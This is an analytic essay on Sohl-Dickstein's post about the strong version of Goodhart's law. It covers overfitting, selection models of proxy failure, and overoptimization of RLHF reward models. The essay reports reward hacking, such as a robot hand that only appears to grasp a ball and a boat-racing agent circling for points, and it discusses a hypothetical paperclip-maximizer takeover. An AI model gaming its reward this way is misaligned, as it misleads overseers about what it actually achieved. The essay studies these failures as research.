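# Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "Too much efficiency makes everything worse" and the strong version of Goodhart's law

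## What the post claims

"Too much efficiency makes everything worse: overfitting and the strong version of Goodhart's law" is a blog post that the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published on 6 November 2022. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measurable stand-in for something people want stops being a reliable guide once they aim at it. Sohl-Dickstein makes the stronger claim that when people pursue the stand-in too effectively, the thing they wanted gets worse. He thinks this problem is already familiar in machine learning as overfitting, where a model fits its training data better and better while doing no better, or worse, on new data. He suspects that the field's remedies for overfitting might also work for schools, markets and elections.

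Sohl-Dickstein was at Google at the time. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, listed him as a senior staff research scientist in Google's Brain group and described him as "most (in)famous for inventing diffusion models", the technique behind many image generators. By 2025, when he gave the MIT talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, he had moved to the AI company Anthropic.

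### Goal and proxy

The *goal* is what one wants, and the *proxy* is the measurable thing one optimizes in its place. Sohl-Dickstein gives an example from his own work. He sometimes wants to show that a new image classifier is good, meaning it correctly labels pictures as "cat", "frog" or "truck". He measures this by its accuracy on a standard set of test images. Training the model on those images would be cheating, because the model could memorize the answers, so he trains it on a different set, the training data.

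He also has to swap the objective. Accuracy counts each image as right or wrong, so a tiny change to the model's parameters usually doesn't change it, and gradient descent, the standard training method, has no slope to follow. Researchers therefore train on a smoother quantity, cross-entropy, which gives the model a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct label. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half, and 6.9 when p is one in a thousand. So the classifier learns from a proxy objective on proxy data, and its maker hopes that it will also do well on the real objective and data.

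El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) express the data half of this arrangement in symbols in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. For a model with parameters ω, the goal G(ω) is minus the average penalty over all the data the model might be given, and the proxy M(ω) is minus the average penalty over the training sample. Nobody can compute G, because nobody has all the data, but a few lines of code are enough to compute M.

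Sohl-Dickstein then describes three stages of training. At first the proxy and the goal improve together because they are similar. A model that learns what separates cats from dogs in one set of photographs has learned something useful about the next set. After a while the usable similarity runs out. Further gains on the training images come from accidental details in them, such as a smudge on three of the frog pictures, and the goal stalls while the proxy keeps improving. If training continues past that point, the goal often gets much worse. He writes that "often the goal will diverge towards infinity".

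That phrase describes an error measure, where larger is worse. It can't apply to accuracy, which is always between 0 and 100%. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the error can grow arbitrarily large as a model becomes more confident in its mistakes.

### From Goodhart's law to the strong version

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the original observation in 1975 about monetary policy in the United Kingdom. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. For instance, a government might notice that the quantity of money rises and falls with spending, and start to use the quantity of money to guide policy. Banks and borrowers would then adjust their behavior, and the quantity of money would stop tracking spending.

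The version most people quote came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's remark in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it in 1997 in an article on audit in British universities. Sohl-Dickstein uses Strathern's sentence and calls Goodhart's own "more clunky". Goodhart may not have been first. The social scientist Donald Campbell had a similar law about social indicators, and Jeff Rodamar has argued that Campbell's came first because versions of it go back to 1969.

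Strathern's sentence describes what happens to the measure, but leaves open what happens to the goal. If everyone at a school studies for the exam and learns more, but the scores no longer distinguish the able pupils from the rest, the measure has failed even though the goal has improved. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart, in which the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero while the goal still climbs to its maximum. So Sohl-Dickstein adds to Goodhart's law when he paraphrases it as the claim that the goal eventually stops improving.

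Sohl-Dickstein's strong version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target and someone optimizes it effectively, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse". He also considered calling it the strong law of unintended consequences, because he thinks the side effects work against the original aim more and more as one gets better at the task. He is less clear about how often this happens. He writes in his opening line that efficiency "can sometimes" lead to worse outcomes, in his account of training that the goal "often" gets worse, and in the law itself that it "will" get worse.

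### Two readings of "worse"

Sohl-Dickstein also makes two claims of different strength about how far the goal falls. The law as he states it requires only that the goal "grow worse". A few lines further on he explains the difference from the ordinary law by writing that the goal ends up "much worse than if you had done nothing at all". He moves from one to the other without comment, and they need separate names:

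- *Decline from the peak*: the goal improves, then loses some of what it gained.
- *Fall below the baseline*: the goal ends worse than it would have been with no optimization at all.

An untrained classifier that chooses among ten kinds of object is guessing, so it is right about 10% of the time. Suppose training raises its accuracy on new images to 92%, and too much training then lowers it to 88%. This decline from the peak is a good reason to have stopped sooner, but not a reason to have left the model untrained. Accuracy would have to drop below 10% to be worse than the untrained baseline.

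The choice of measure can change the verdict, though. A model that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, about 2.3, on every image. Another model might get 90% of images right with near certainty, but give the true label a probability of one in ten trillion on the other 10%. Its loss is about 30 on each mistake, so its average loss is about 3.0. This model is worse than uniform guessing by cross-entropy but far better by accuracy. A loss that grows towards infinity is therefore weak evidence for the "done nothing at all" claim, since Sohl-Dickstein said he wanted his classifier to be accurate.

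Other writers define "strong" differently. Manheim and Garrabrant do not separate useless optimization from harmful optimization, and describe using a metric until further optimization is "ineffective or harmful". El-Mhamdi and Hoang have a weak law for the useless case and a strong law for the harmful one, which they detect by a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options. This is close to decline from the peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the expected goal falls to its minimum, which entails a fall below the baseline. Neither El-Mhamdi and Hoang nor Majka and El-Mhamdi cite the post, and a result about "strong Goodhart" under one definition need not support the claim of the same name under another.

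### Two footnotes on overfitting

The post's title pairs overfitting with the strong version of Goodhart's law, but Sohl-Dickstein distinguishes them in a footnote. Overfitting, he writes, means that the proxy improves more than the goal, not that the goal is "growing worse in an absolute sense". A student whose practice scores rise by 20 points while exam scores rise by 5 has overfitted in this sense but is still learning. The footnote also lists related concepts, such as perverse incentives and Goodhart's curse. In his view, the mechanism of Goodhart's curse explains why the gap between proxy and goal widens, but not why the goal gets worse in absolute terms.

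In the body of the post, he uses "overfitting" more loosely, for the stall and later for the decline as well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define it differently, as a fit to the training data so close that it becomes counterproductive. It seems best to use the word for both a lag and a decline, and to say which one is meant.

In another footnote, Sohl-Dickstein concedes that he "glosses over a lot of variation", and that a subfield studies how overfitting differs depending on whether a model has too few parameters to fit its data, about enough, or far more than enough. He maintains that the basic pattern of improvement followed by decline "holds broadly".

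I think that admission is significant if the pattern is supposed to be a law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that today's deep neural networks usually do best when they have a huge surplus of parameters and fit their training data perfectly. Many learning algorithms also show *double descent*, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the training error goes down. In those cases, the third stage Sohl-Dickstein describes does occur, but further optimization would bring the error on new data back down.

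### The social examples and the six remedies

Sohl-Dickstein argues that the same trouble should appear outside machine learning, because most of what people try to do more efficiently is related to good outcomes but not identical to them. He lists eight examples and warns that they are "possibly facile". Access to nutrient-rich food stands in for a healthy population, and the result is an obesity epidemic. Popular support stands in for leaders who serve the public, and the winners are experts at manipulating opinion. Making ideas easy to share was supposed to inform people and instead gave them filter bubbles and conspiracy theories. The list also includes school tests, bonuses for publications and an AI-run paperclip factory. He supplies no measurements, and the examples do not all support the same reading. Obesity is a real harm of abundant food, but a population with no access to nutritious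 food is hardly healthier, so that example shows at most a decline from the peak. In his addiction example, the brain's reward pathway stands in for a well-lived life, and the result looks more like a fall below the baseline, at least for the addict.

If the analogy is good for anything, he reasons, some of the remedies should transfer. He gives six.

| Remedy | What it does in machine learning | One of his suggestions for society |
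|---|---|---|
| Better proxies | Makes the training examples resemble the cases the model will face | Change laws, incentives and norms to encourage the goal more directly |
| Regularization | Adds a penalty, often on the squared size of the parameters, that keeps the model simple | Charge a small fee for every email |
| Noise | Jitters inputs, parameters or internal state, so the model cannot rely on incidental details | Give quizzes at random times |
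| Early stopping | Ends training when the error on a separate set of validation data starts to rise | Suspend trading when volatility passes a threshold |
| Less capacity | Makes the model too small to overfit | Limit campaign finance |
| More capacity | Makes the model big enough to fit the training data without doing worse elsewhere | Invest in basic research in clean energy |

Regularization is attractive because nobody has to identify the bad behaviour in advance. According to Sohl-Dickstein, a penalty on almost any departure from the typical will work, so he can propose penalties as different as a progressive tax and a court fee that grows with the square of the number of lawsuits an organization files.

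Sohl-Dickstein's most detailed proposal for adding noise is a lottery for places at a competitive school or in a sought-after job. The school or employer would rank the candidates, then make offers with a probability proportional to 1/(k + rank), where k is roughly the number of top-tier candidates. With k at 100, the first-ranked candidate has about twice the chance of the hundredth and about eleven times the chance of the thousandth. Moving up from 40th to 35th place barely changes a candidate's chance, so candidates have less reason to spend months polishing an application. A low-ranked candidate also occasionally gets in.

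Sohl-Dickstein calls early stopping "the single most effective tool we have to prevent catastrophic overfitting". He lists both reducing and increasing capacity as remedies because the worst overfitting comes from models whose capacity roughly matches the task, which he illustrates with a small experiment on ten data points. He does not endorse everything he lists. One of his examples of increasing capacity is to abolish all privacy so that everyone can trust everyone, which he calls dystopian, and he thinks it is "a terrible idea" to fix institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing the wrong goals.

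### The call for research, and the reception

Near the end, Sohl-Dickstein asks scientists to build "formal (mathematical) bridges" between results on overfitting and problems in economics, political science, management and elsewhere. For example, he suggests using PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how far a model's performance on new data can fall short of its performance in training, to work out how much power unions should have if the aim is to maximize workers' wealth. He admits that he is suggesting this "blithely". Some of the mathematics is still missing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law and have theorems about the law, list predicting overfitting among their open problems.

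The post was Sohl-Dickstein's first, and it quickly attracted readers. Prompt Hunt Newsletter's *Goodhart's Law and Overfitting* reprinted his tweet announcing it, with the remark that it "isn't about AI", although its ideas coloured his fears about AI. On 11 November 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it an "Excellent post" and said "Underfitting is underrated", in a comment preserved on the recommendation site upcarta. Other readers sent Sohl-Dickstein related work. Leo Gao pointed out the term "overoptimization", which he liked and had added to his footnote within three days.

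Every's *The Optimal Level of Optimization* (2023) retold the argument for a general audience, but it mistakenly warns against "too much optimization against a goal". In Sohl-Dickstein's account, the harm comes from optimizing the proxy rather than the goal.

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, cite the post for the claim that overly efficient optimization of a proxy "reliably" becomes "actively harmful". They assume this claim without testing it, and argue that a diverse and changing population of proxies limits the damage. Their "reliably" is also much stronger than the "sometimes" Sohl-Dickstein began with.

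## How optimizing a proxy can make the goal worse

By definition, someone who optimizes a proxy should expect to achieve less of the goal than someone who optimizes the goal itself. Stuart Armstrong, in *The reverse Goodhart problem*, separates this truism from the claim that under strong optimization of the proxy, the goal rises more slowly and then starts to fall. The claim that the goal falls can be false, so it needs a mechanism that explains why the fall would happen.

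### Errors of selection

The best-known candidate explanation is the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average, because the highest estimate tends to be too high. In their illustration, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is therefore the expected disappointment. With a hundred such options, it would be about 2.5. But however many options there are, the chosen one is worth 0, the same as a random pick.

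Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of this effect with Goodhart's law. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, a powerful agent that maximizes a proxy instead of people's true values will in effect seek out cases where the proxy is too high. The example of the three worthless options supports Sohl-Dickstein's objection that this widens the gap between proxy and goal without making the goal itself worse.

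His objection holds whenever the error is independent of the goal, meaning that knowing an option's quality doesn't help predict its error. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa set the proof as an exercise in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). Suppose someone keeps only the options whose proxy, V + X, exceeds a threshold t, where V is the goal and X is the error. Among options with a particular error x, this keeps the ones with V above t − x. Throwing out low values can't lower an average, so for every x the options kept are at least as good on average as the options as a whole. So when the error is independent, selecting on a proxy is never worse on average than picking at random.

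When the errors are unequal, however, choosing the option with the highest estimate can be worse than choosing at random. In an example from *Goodhart's Curse*, five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five other actions are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are right on average. Yet one of the bad actions gets the highest estimate about 90% of the time, so the expected result is about −$17, compared with −$5 for a random pick. This happens because the worst actions also have the noisiest estimates. Sohl-Dickstein's objection therefore doesn't apply to the optimizer's curse in general.

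### Trade-offs and starting points

Picking from a list is a simplified model of optimization. Gradient descent follows slopes instead, and in *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart* (2019), Scott Garrabrant asked what difference that makes. Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a colleague answered with an experiment. They used a small neural network as the true goal and trained a second network on 50 points from it as the proxy. Points found by gradient descent on the proxy had lower true value than random points with the same proxy score. When they trained the proxy to match the goal's slopes instead of its values, the points found by gradient descent had higher true value than the random ones. Gradient descent can evidently exploit errors that random sampling rarely hits, but a comparison at equal proxy scores doesn't show that optimizing the proxy made the true value fall.

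Another respondent, John Maxwell, argued that if the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of constant size, one should maximize the proxy as hard as possible. He added that the noise is likely to be larger for inputs unlike the training data.

John Wentworth then tried, in *Constructing Goodhart* (2019), to find a model in which optimizing something close to what you want gives worse results than not optimizing at all. He called this "surprisingly non-trivial", since adding noise to the goal doesn't produce that result. His model is a nail factory where the value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails, but the managers reward only number. Buying machines affects only the number, so the reward leads to good decisions about machines. Changing the mould also affects size, and the reward favours a smaller mould, which yields more but tinier nails.

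Even this need not do harm. A factory with a randomly chosen mould is as likely to make nails that are too big as too small, and shrinking a giant mould improves both number and size. Wentworth answers that real factories don't start at random. Managers have already made the changes that improve one thing without worsening another. This leaves the factory at a Pareto optimum, where any further gain on one measure means a loss on some other, so making more nails means making worse ones. The total value may still rise for a while, for example if the staff had been perfectionists, but continued pressure to make more nails takes the factory past the best balance of number and quality.

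How bad the result looks depends on where the factory began. The philosopher Sven Neth gives a numerical example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Two goods, x and y, can't go below 0, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The goal is x + y and the proxy is x. Maximizing the proxy pushes y down to 0 and x up to about 4.25, so the goal also ends at about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who began at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who began at (2, 2), with a total of 4.

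The result also depends on how low y can fall. If y could fall to −10, x would reach only 4.32 and the total would be about −5.7, lower than at either starting point. Neth uses the example to criticize a 2020 theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which guarantees harm only if a neglected good can fall low enough.

### An overfitting example in full

In the discussion under *Constructing Goodhart*, a reader proposed overfitting as a simple case where optimizing a proxy does harm. Another agreed that it fits Wentworth's model, but said that most cures for overfitting are specific to it and don't generalize to problems in management. Sohl-Dickstein's post suggests that they do generalize. A model with two weights is enough to show when overfitting produces each kind of "worse".

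Suppose the true weights are (1, 0), so the first feature matters and the second doesn't. Because of noise, the weights that best fit the training data are (1, 20). Training starts at (0, 0). The error surface has a curvature of 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second, like a long valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor. The floor is nearly flat because the second feature hardly varies in the data. The data therefore contain little information about its weight, so noise can push the fitted value far from the true one.

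Gradient descent moves quickly where the surface is steep and slowly where it is flat. With very small steps, the weights after time t are

w₁ = 1 − e^(−t) and w₂ = 20(1 − e^(−0.01t)).

The error on new data is the squared distance of each weight from its true value, multiplied by the curvature in that direction. The training error has the same form, with distances measured from (1, 20). Counting both from their minimum, and using 0.01 × 20² = 4, we get

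test error = e^(−2t) + 4(1 − e^(−0.01t))²

training error = e^(−2t) + 4e^(−0.02t).

| Time t | Weights | Test error | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| 3.3 | (0.96, 0.65) | 0.006 | 3.7 |
| 69 | (1, 10) | 1 | 1 |
| Limit | (1, 20) | 4 | 0 |

The model learns nearly all of the real pattern before the irrelevant weight has moved far. After that, only the noise is left to learn. The test error rises above its starting value, the baseline, at about t = 69 and ends at four times that value. The training error falls throughout, so it doesn't show that the model is getting worse on the test data.

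If the training optimum is at (1, 3) instead, the test error falls to about 0.0003 near t = 5 and then rises to 0.01 × 3² = 0.09. That is hundreds of times its lowest value, but still less than a tenth of its value before training.

Complete training and no training give the same error at a displacement of 10, because 0.01 × 10² equals the untrained model's error of 1. More generally, in a model of this kind, complete training is worse than none only if fitting the noise adds more error than learning the real pattern removes. That can easily happen when the data are noisy and there is little to learn. A classifier whose accuracy has risen from 10% to 90% is still far better than an untrained one.

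The calculation assumes that new data resemble the training data. If the second feature varied as much as the first in new data, a displacement of 3 would produce an error of 9 instead of 0.09, and the fit that looked harmless would be nine times as bad as no training. This is a numerical example of Maxwell's warning about unfamiliar inputs.

### Capacity and double descent

Sohl-Dickstein argues that a model whose capacity closely matches its task can do well on the proxy only by doing "*extreme things everywhere else*". He presents this as only one common cause of the goal getting worse, in a field that is not yet fully understood.

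Sohl-Dickstein demonstrates this with ten data points, each a pair of numbers x and y. A model with four parameters can't pass through all ten points, but it follows them smoothly. A model with ten parameters passes through every point, but it swings so wildly elsewhere that it would predict y very poorly for a new x. A model with 10,000 parameters also passes through every point, and it runs smoothly between them.

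These models are linear in their parameters, so fitting ten points means solving ten linear equations. With ten parameters there is normally only one solution, which may have enormous weights. With 10,000 parameters there are infinitely many solutions, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, which tends to give a smooth function.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the strong version of Goodhart's law. The models with ten and 10,000 parameters both fit the data perfectly, so their proxy scores are equal, but one is good and the other terrible. The difference comes from their capacity, not from how far the proxy was optimized. The figure also compares finished models of different sizes rather than one model as it trains for longer.

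Sohl-Dickstein's rule for when optimizing a proxy might hurt the goal is too broad even for his own figure. He counts capacity as roughly matched if the number of parameters is within "a few orders of magnitude" of the number of examples. With ten examples, that range easily includes the model with four parameters, and the one with 10,000 is only three orders of magnitude away, but neither model has this problem.

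Double descent is the general form of this result. It appears both during training and as models grow. As models grow, the error peaks near the size at which a model can just fit its training data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that even some forms of linear regression usually do best with a massive surplus of parameters. More optimization is then worse only in the middle of the curve. Stopping when the error rises is a good decision if no more capacity or training is available, but it may be a bad one otherwise.

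### Rare, large discrepancies

El-Mhamdi and Hoang have a model meant for any kind of proxy. Each option has a goal value G and a proxy value M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy. Optimizing means keeping only the top fraction of options by M. They first assume that G and ξ are independent. In that case, what happens to G as the fraction shrinks depends on the tail of the discrepancy, that is, on how common very large values are.

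Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a random option averages 0.5, and the discrepancy is exponential with an average of 0.1. Among options whose discrepancy exceeds some level, the share that exceeds it by at least another 0.1 is then the same whatever the level. Because of this, once the threshold for M passes 1, raising it removes the same share of good and bad options. The average goal stays at about 0.9, so more optimization neither helps nor hurts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart.

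If the goal G and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, G keeps improving on average as the proxy M increases. When their variances are equal, G rises by an average of one unit for every two units of M. The correlation between M and G among the top options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the discrepancy's standard deviation is a fifth of the goal's, the proxy remains a good guide to the goal until selection narrows to roughly the top one in 270,000 options.

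A power-law discrepancy has a heavy tail, so enormous values are rare but not negligible. In this example, the goal still lies between 0 and 1, and the density of the discrepancy falls as x^(−3.5). To pass a threshold of 1.1, a perfect option needs a discrepancy above 0.1, while a worthless one needs a discrepancy above 1.1, which is about 400 times rarer. At a threshold of 10, the perfect option has almost lost its advantage, because a discrepancy above 10 is only 1.3 times rarer than one above 9. If typical discrepancies are tiny, the average goal among options that pass first climbs close to 1 as the threshold rises, then drops to 0.88 at a threshold of 1.1, 0.64 at 2 and 0.52 at 10, and returns to 0.5 in the limit.

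So the goal loses everything it gained and no more, as it must by Thomas and Kwa's proof. They call this return to the starting level "catastrophic", although it is no worse than choosing at random. It is an empirical question whether real proxies, including the learned rewards that developers use to train language models, have such tails.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top half may already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These estimates assume a bounded goal. If the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy between proxy and goal, the proxy becomes a better guide as selection tightens. Even when the discrepancy has the heavier tail, selection in one of their examples becomes harmful only at about the top one in four million.

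They also tried a log-normal discrepancy numerically and found that the goal rose, fell and then rose above its earlier peak, much like double descent. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it can't last, because a log-normal tail is heavy enough for Thomas and Kwa's result to apply, so the average goal must eventually return to 0.5.

The power-law case with a bounded goal is a good test of what each author means by "strong":

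| Source | Meaning of "strong" | Verdict on the power-law case |
|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein | The goal grows worse; he also writes that it ends worse than with no optimization | Grows worse, but does not end below the baseline |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options | Strong |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | The expected goal falls to its minimum | Weak |

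### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

In this model of selection, the goal can fall below the baseline only if the discrepancy depends on the goal. The overfitting example meets that condition. If the goal is minus the test error and the proxy is minus the training error, the discrepancy is 0.4w₂ − 4, which grows with w₂, the weight that increases the test error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in their Theorem 6 that the harm can be unlimited. They construct a goal that is never positive and averages −1. The discrepancy has a mean of 0 and the same variance at every value of the goal, so checking for bias or unequal noise would reveal no problem. But its power-law tail gets heavier as options get worse, with an exponent of 5 for the best options, 4.1 for options worth −9, and close to 4 for the very worst. As selection tightens, more of the selected options come from the bad ones, where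 the tail is heaviest, and the average goal falls towards minus infinity. The theorem doesn't show how often real proxies have this property. People who game a measure may create this kind of dependence on purpose.

But dependence between the goal and the discrepancy isn't enough to make optimization harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the case where the two are jointly normal and correlated. The expected value of the goal is then a linear function of the proxy, so a proxy that is positively correlated with the goal at the outset stays helpful however hard one optimizes it.

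In their heavy-tailed example, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large discrepancies go with small values of the goal. As the threshold for the proxy rises, the expected goal falls towards 0, its minimum. They find that it falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, which seems to contradict the rule that heavy tails are the dangerous ones. If the smallest possible discrepancy is 1, the expected goal at a threshold of 100 is about one ten-thousandth with a tail exponent of 3 and about one millionth with an exponent of 4, which gives a lighter tail.

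But the lighter tail looks worse only because the same threshold selects more narrowly. A threshold of 100 keeps one option in ten thousand with the heavier tail and one in a million with the lighter one. Among the top one in a million options, the expected goal is about one millionth with either tail.

The closest thing to a practical case is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation algorithm whose users come to like whatever it shows them. The proxy is the users' predicted satisfaction, and the prediction underestimates how quickly their tastes drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the best proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't give the candidates' average goal score, so the result doesn't show whether a random choice would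 have done better. They also say the example is too simple to be compelling evidence about practice.

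## Misspecified rewards in AI

Nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers of language models train a second network, called a *reward model*, to score answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to predict these choices. The developers then use its score as a proxy for what people want and train the language model, called the *policy*, to give answers that score highly.

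The score can be wrong because the reward model had too few comparisons to learn from, or because the policy drifted towards answers unlike any in those comparisons. People may also have marked the worse answer as better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball instead of grasping it.

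More data usually helps with ordinary overfitting, because the accidents of a small sample average out in a large one, but it doesn't help the robot hand. More comparisons by the same people would train the reward model to reproduce their mistake more precisely, and more practice would make the hand better at appearing to grasp the object. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes a similar case in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent circled endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race. More play would only have made it circle more efficiently. A penalty on complexity may not help either, since "looks grasped" can be a simpler rule than "is grasped".

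### Sohl-Dickstein's fears about AI

The paperclip factory is the only AI system among the post's eight examples. Its owners want to become wealthy, but the AI maximizes the number of paperclips and turns the whole solar system, including the owners, into paperclips. This is the post's clearest example of an outcome worse than the baseline, but it is hypothetical. Sohl-Dickstein writes that the strong version of Goodhart's law "underlies most of my personal fears around AI", because AI will make people more efficient at almost everything very quickly.

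Sohl-Dickstein returned to the subject in March 2023 in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He cites the Goodhart post to explain why strongly optimizing a slightly wrong goal could end in disaster, but argues that this is unlikely. He thinks more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, so a very intelligent AI would probably not pursue any single goal consistently. His evidence was a pilot study in which five acquaintances ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

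In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, from September 2023, Sohl-Dickstein applies the law to society. He argues that many institutions work only because people pursue proxies inefficiently. Presidential candidates, for instance, pursue electoral votes, and he expects that those who get too good at it will lie and damage the electoral system. AI could make people more efficient at pursuing many such proxies "all at once". The danger he draws from the Goodhart post is mainly that people will use AI to pursue bad proxies. He lists an AI's superhuman pursuit of a misaligned objective as a separate risk, which he considers improbable but potentially severe.

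Sohl-Dickstein later tested the hot mess theory with Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They divided the errors of AI models into bias, as when a model always picks the same wrong answer, and variance, as when it picks a different wrong answer each time. In every task and frontier model they tested, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer. But they believe their tasks had no meaningful reward misspecification. Their results therefore don't count against the strong version of Goodhart's law. They worry that the bias introduced by a badly specified objective would come to dominate as models become more capable and other errors shrink.

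The post has few documented uses in the debate about misspecified rewards. Andrej Karpathy's recommendation on upcarta is about politics, science, organizations and daily life. The most direct link is that Leo Gao suggested the term "overoptimization", which he took from a recent paper. This was presumably his own paper with Schulman and Hilton, which came out a few weeks before the post.

### The gold reward model

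Gao and his colleagues wanted to measure how performance on the true goal changes as one optimizes a proxy, but collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. They replaced the humans with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

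They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, they had the language model write n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To measure how far the optimized policy had moved from the original, they used the *KL divergence*,

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the new and the original policy give answer x. It is 0 when the two policies are identical. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

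Two curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here R is the average gold score, with the starting score set to 0, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces it. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope approaches infinity.

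Gao and colleagues report that the gold score rises to a peak and then falls. Only by extending their curves can one conclude that it falls below its starting value. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at 1,000 answers, the score would return to its starting value at about 50 billion. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Since d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, this would take about 2.7 times the optimal amount of training, which is much easier to do by accident. Gao and colleagues expect an "unbounded loss of utility" in the limit, but this is an extrapolation.

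Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect from Sohl-Dickstein's argument. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.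 Gao and colleagues tried only these two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence that more capable policies don't overoptimize more.

One sample question in the experiment is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy model ranked "A sponge" highest, and the gold model scored it 0.48. The proxy's top choice out of 100 described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Its top choice out of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model can evidently be wrong too. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models but not the gap between the labels and what people want, which the researchers call its main limitation.

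*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fit these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so penalizing one known flaw isn't enough.

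Sohl-Dickstein's remedy of better proxies has some theoretical support here. Developers can collect fresh human judgements during training and fit a new reward model to the policy's current answers. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, k rounds raise the final gold score by βd log k. At the distance where a single round's score would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times that score. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

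### Early stopping

Early stopping works for a classifier because validation data make it easy to check whether training is still serving the goal. A designer with a misspecified reward often has no such check. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule for this situation that needs only a limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" considers environments with a finite number of states and actions. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. Each policy is then a point in a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction. The further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it earns. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, a step straight along the proxy also increases the true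 reward. But the path eventually hits a face of the solid and has to continue along it, and moving in this new direction may reduce the true reward.

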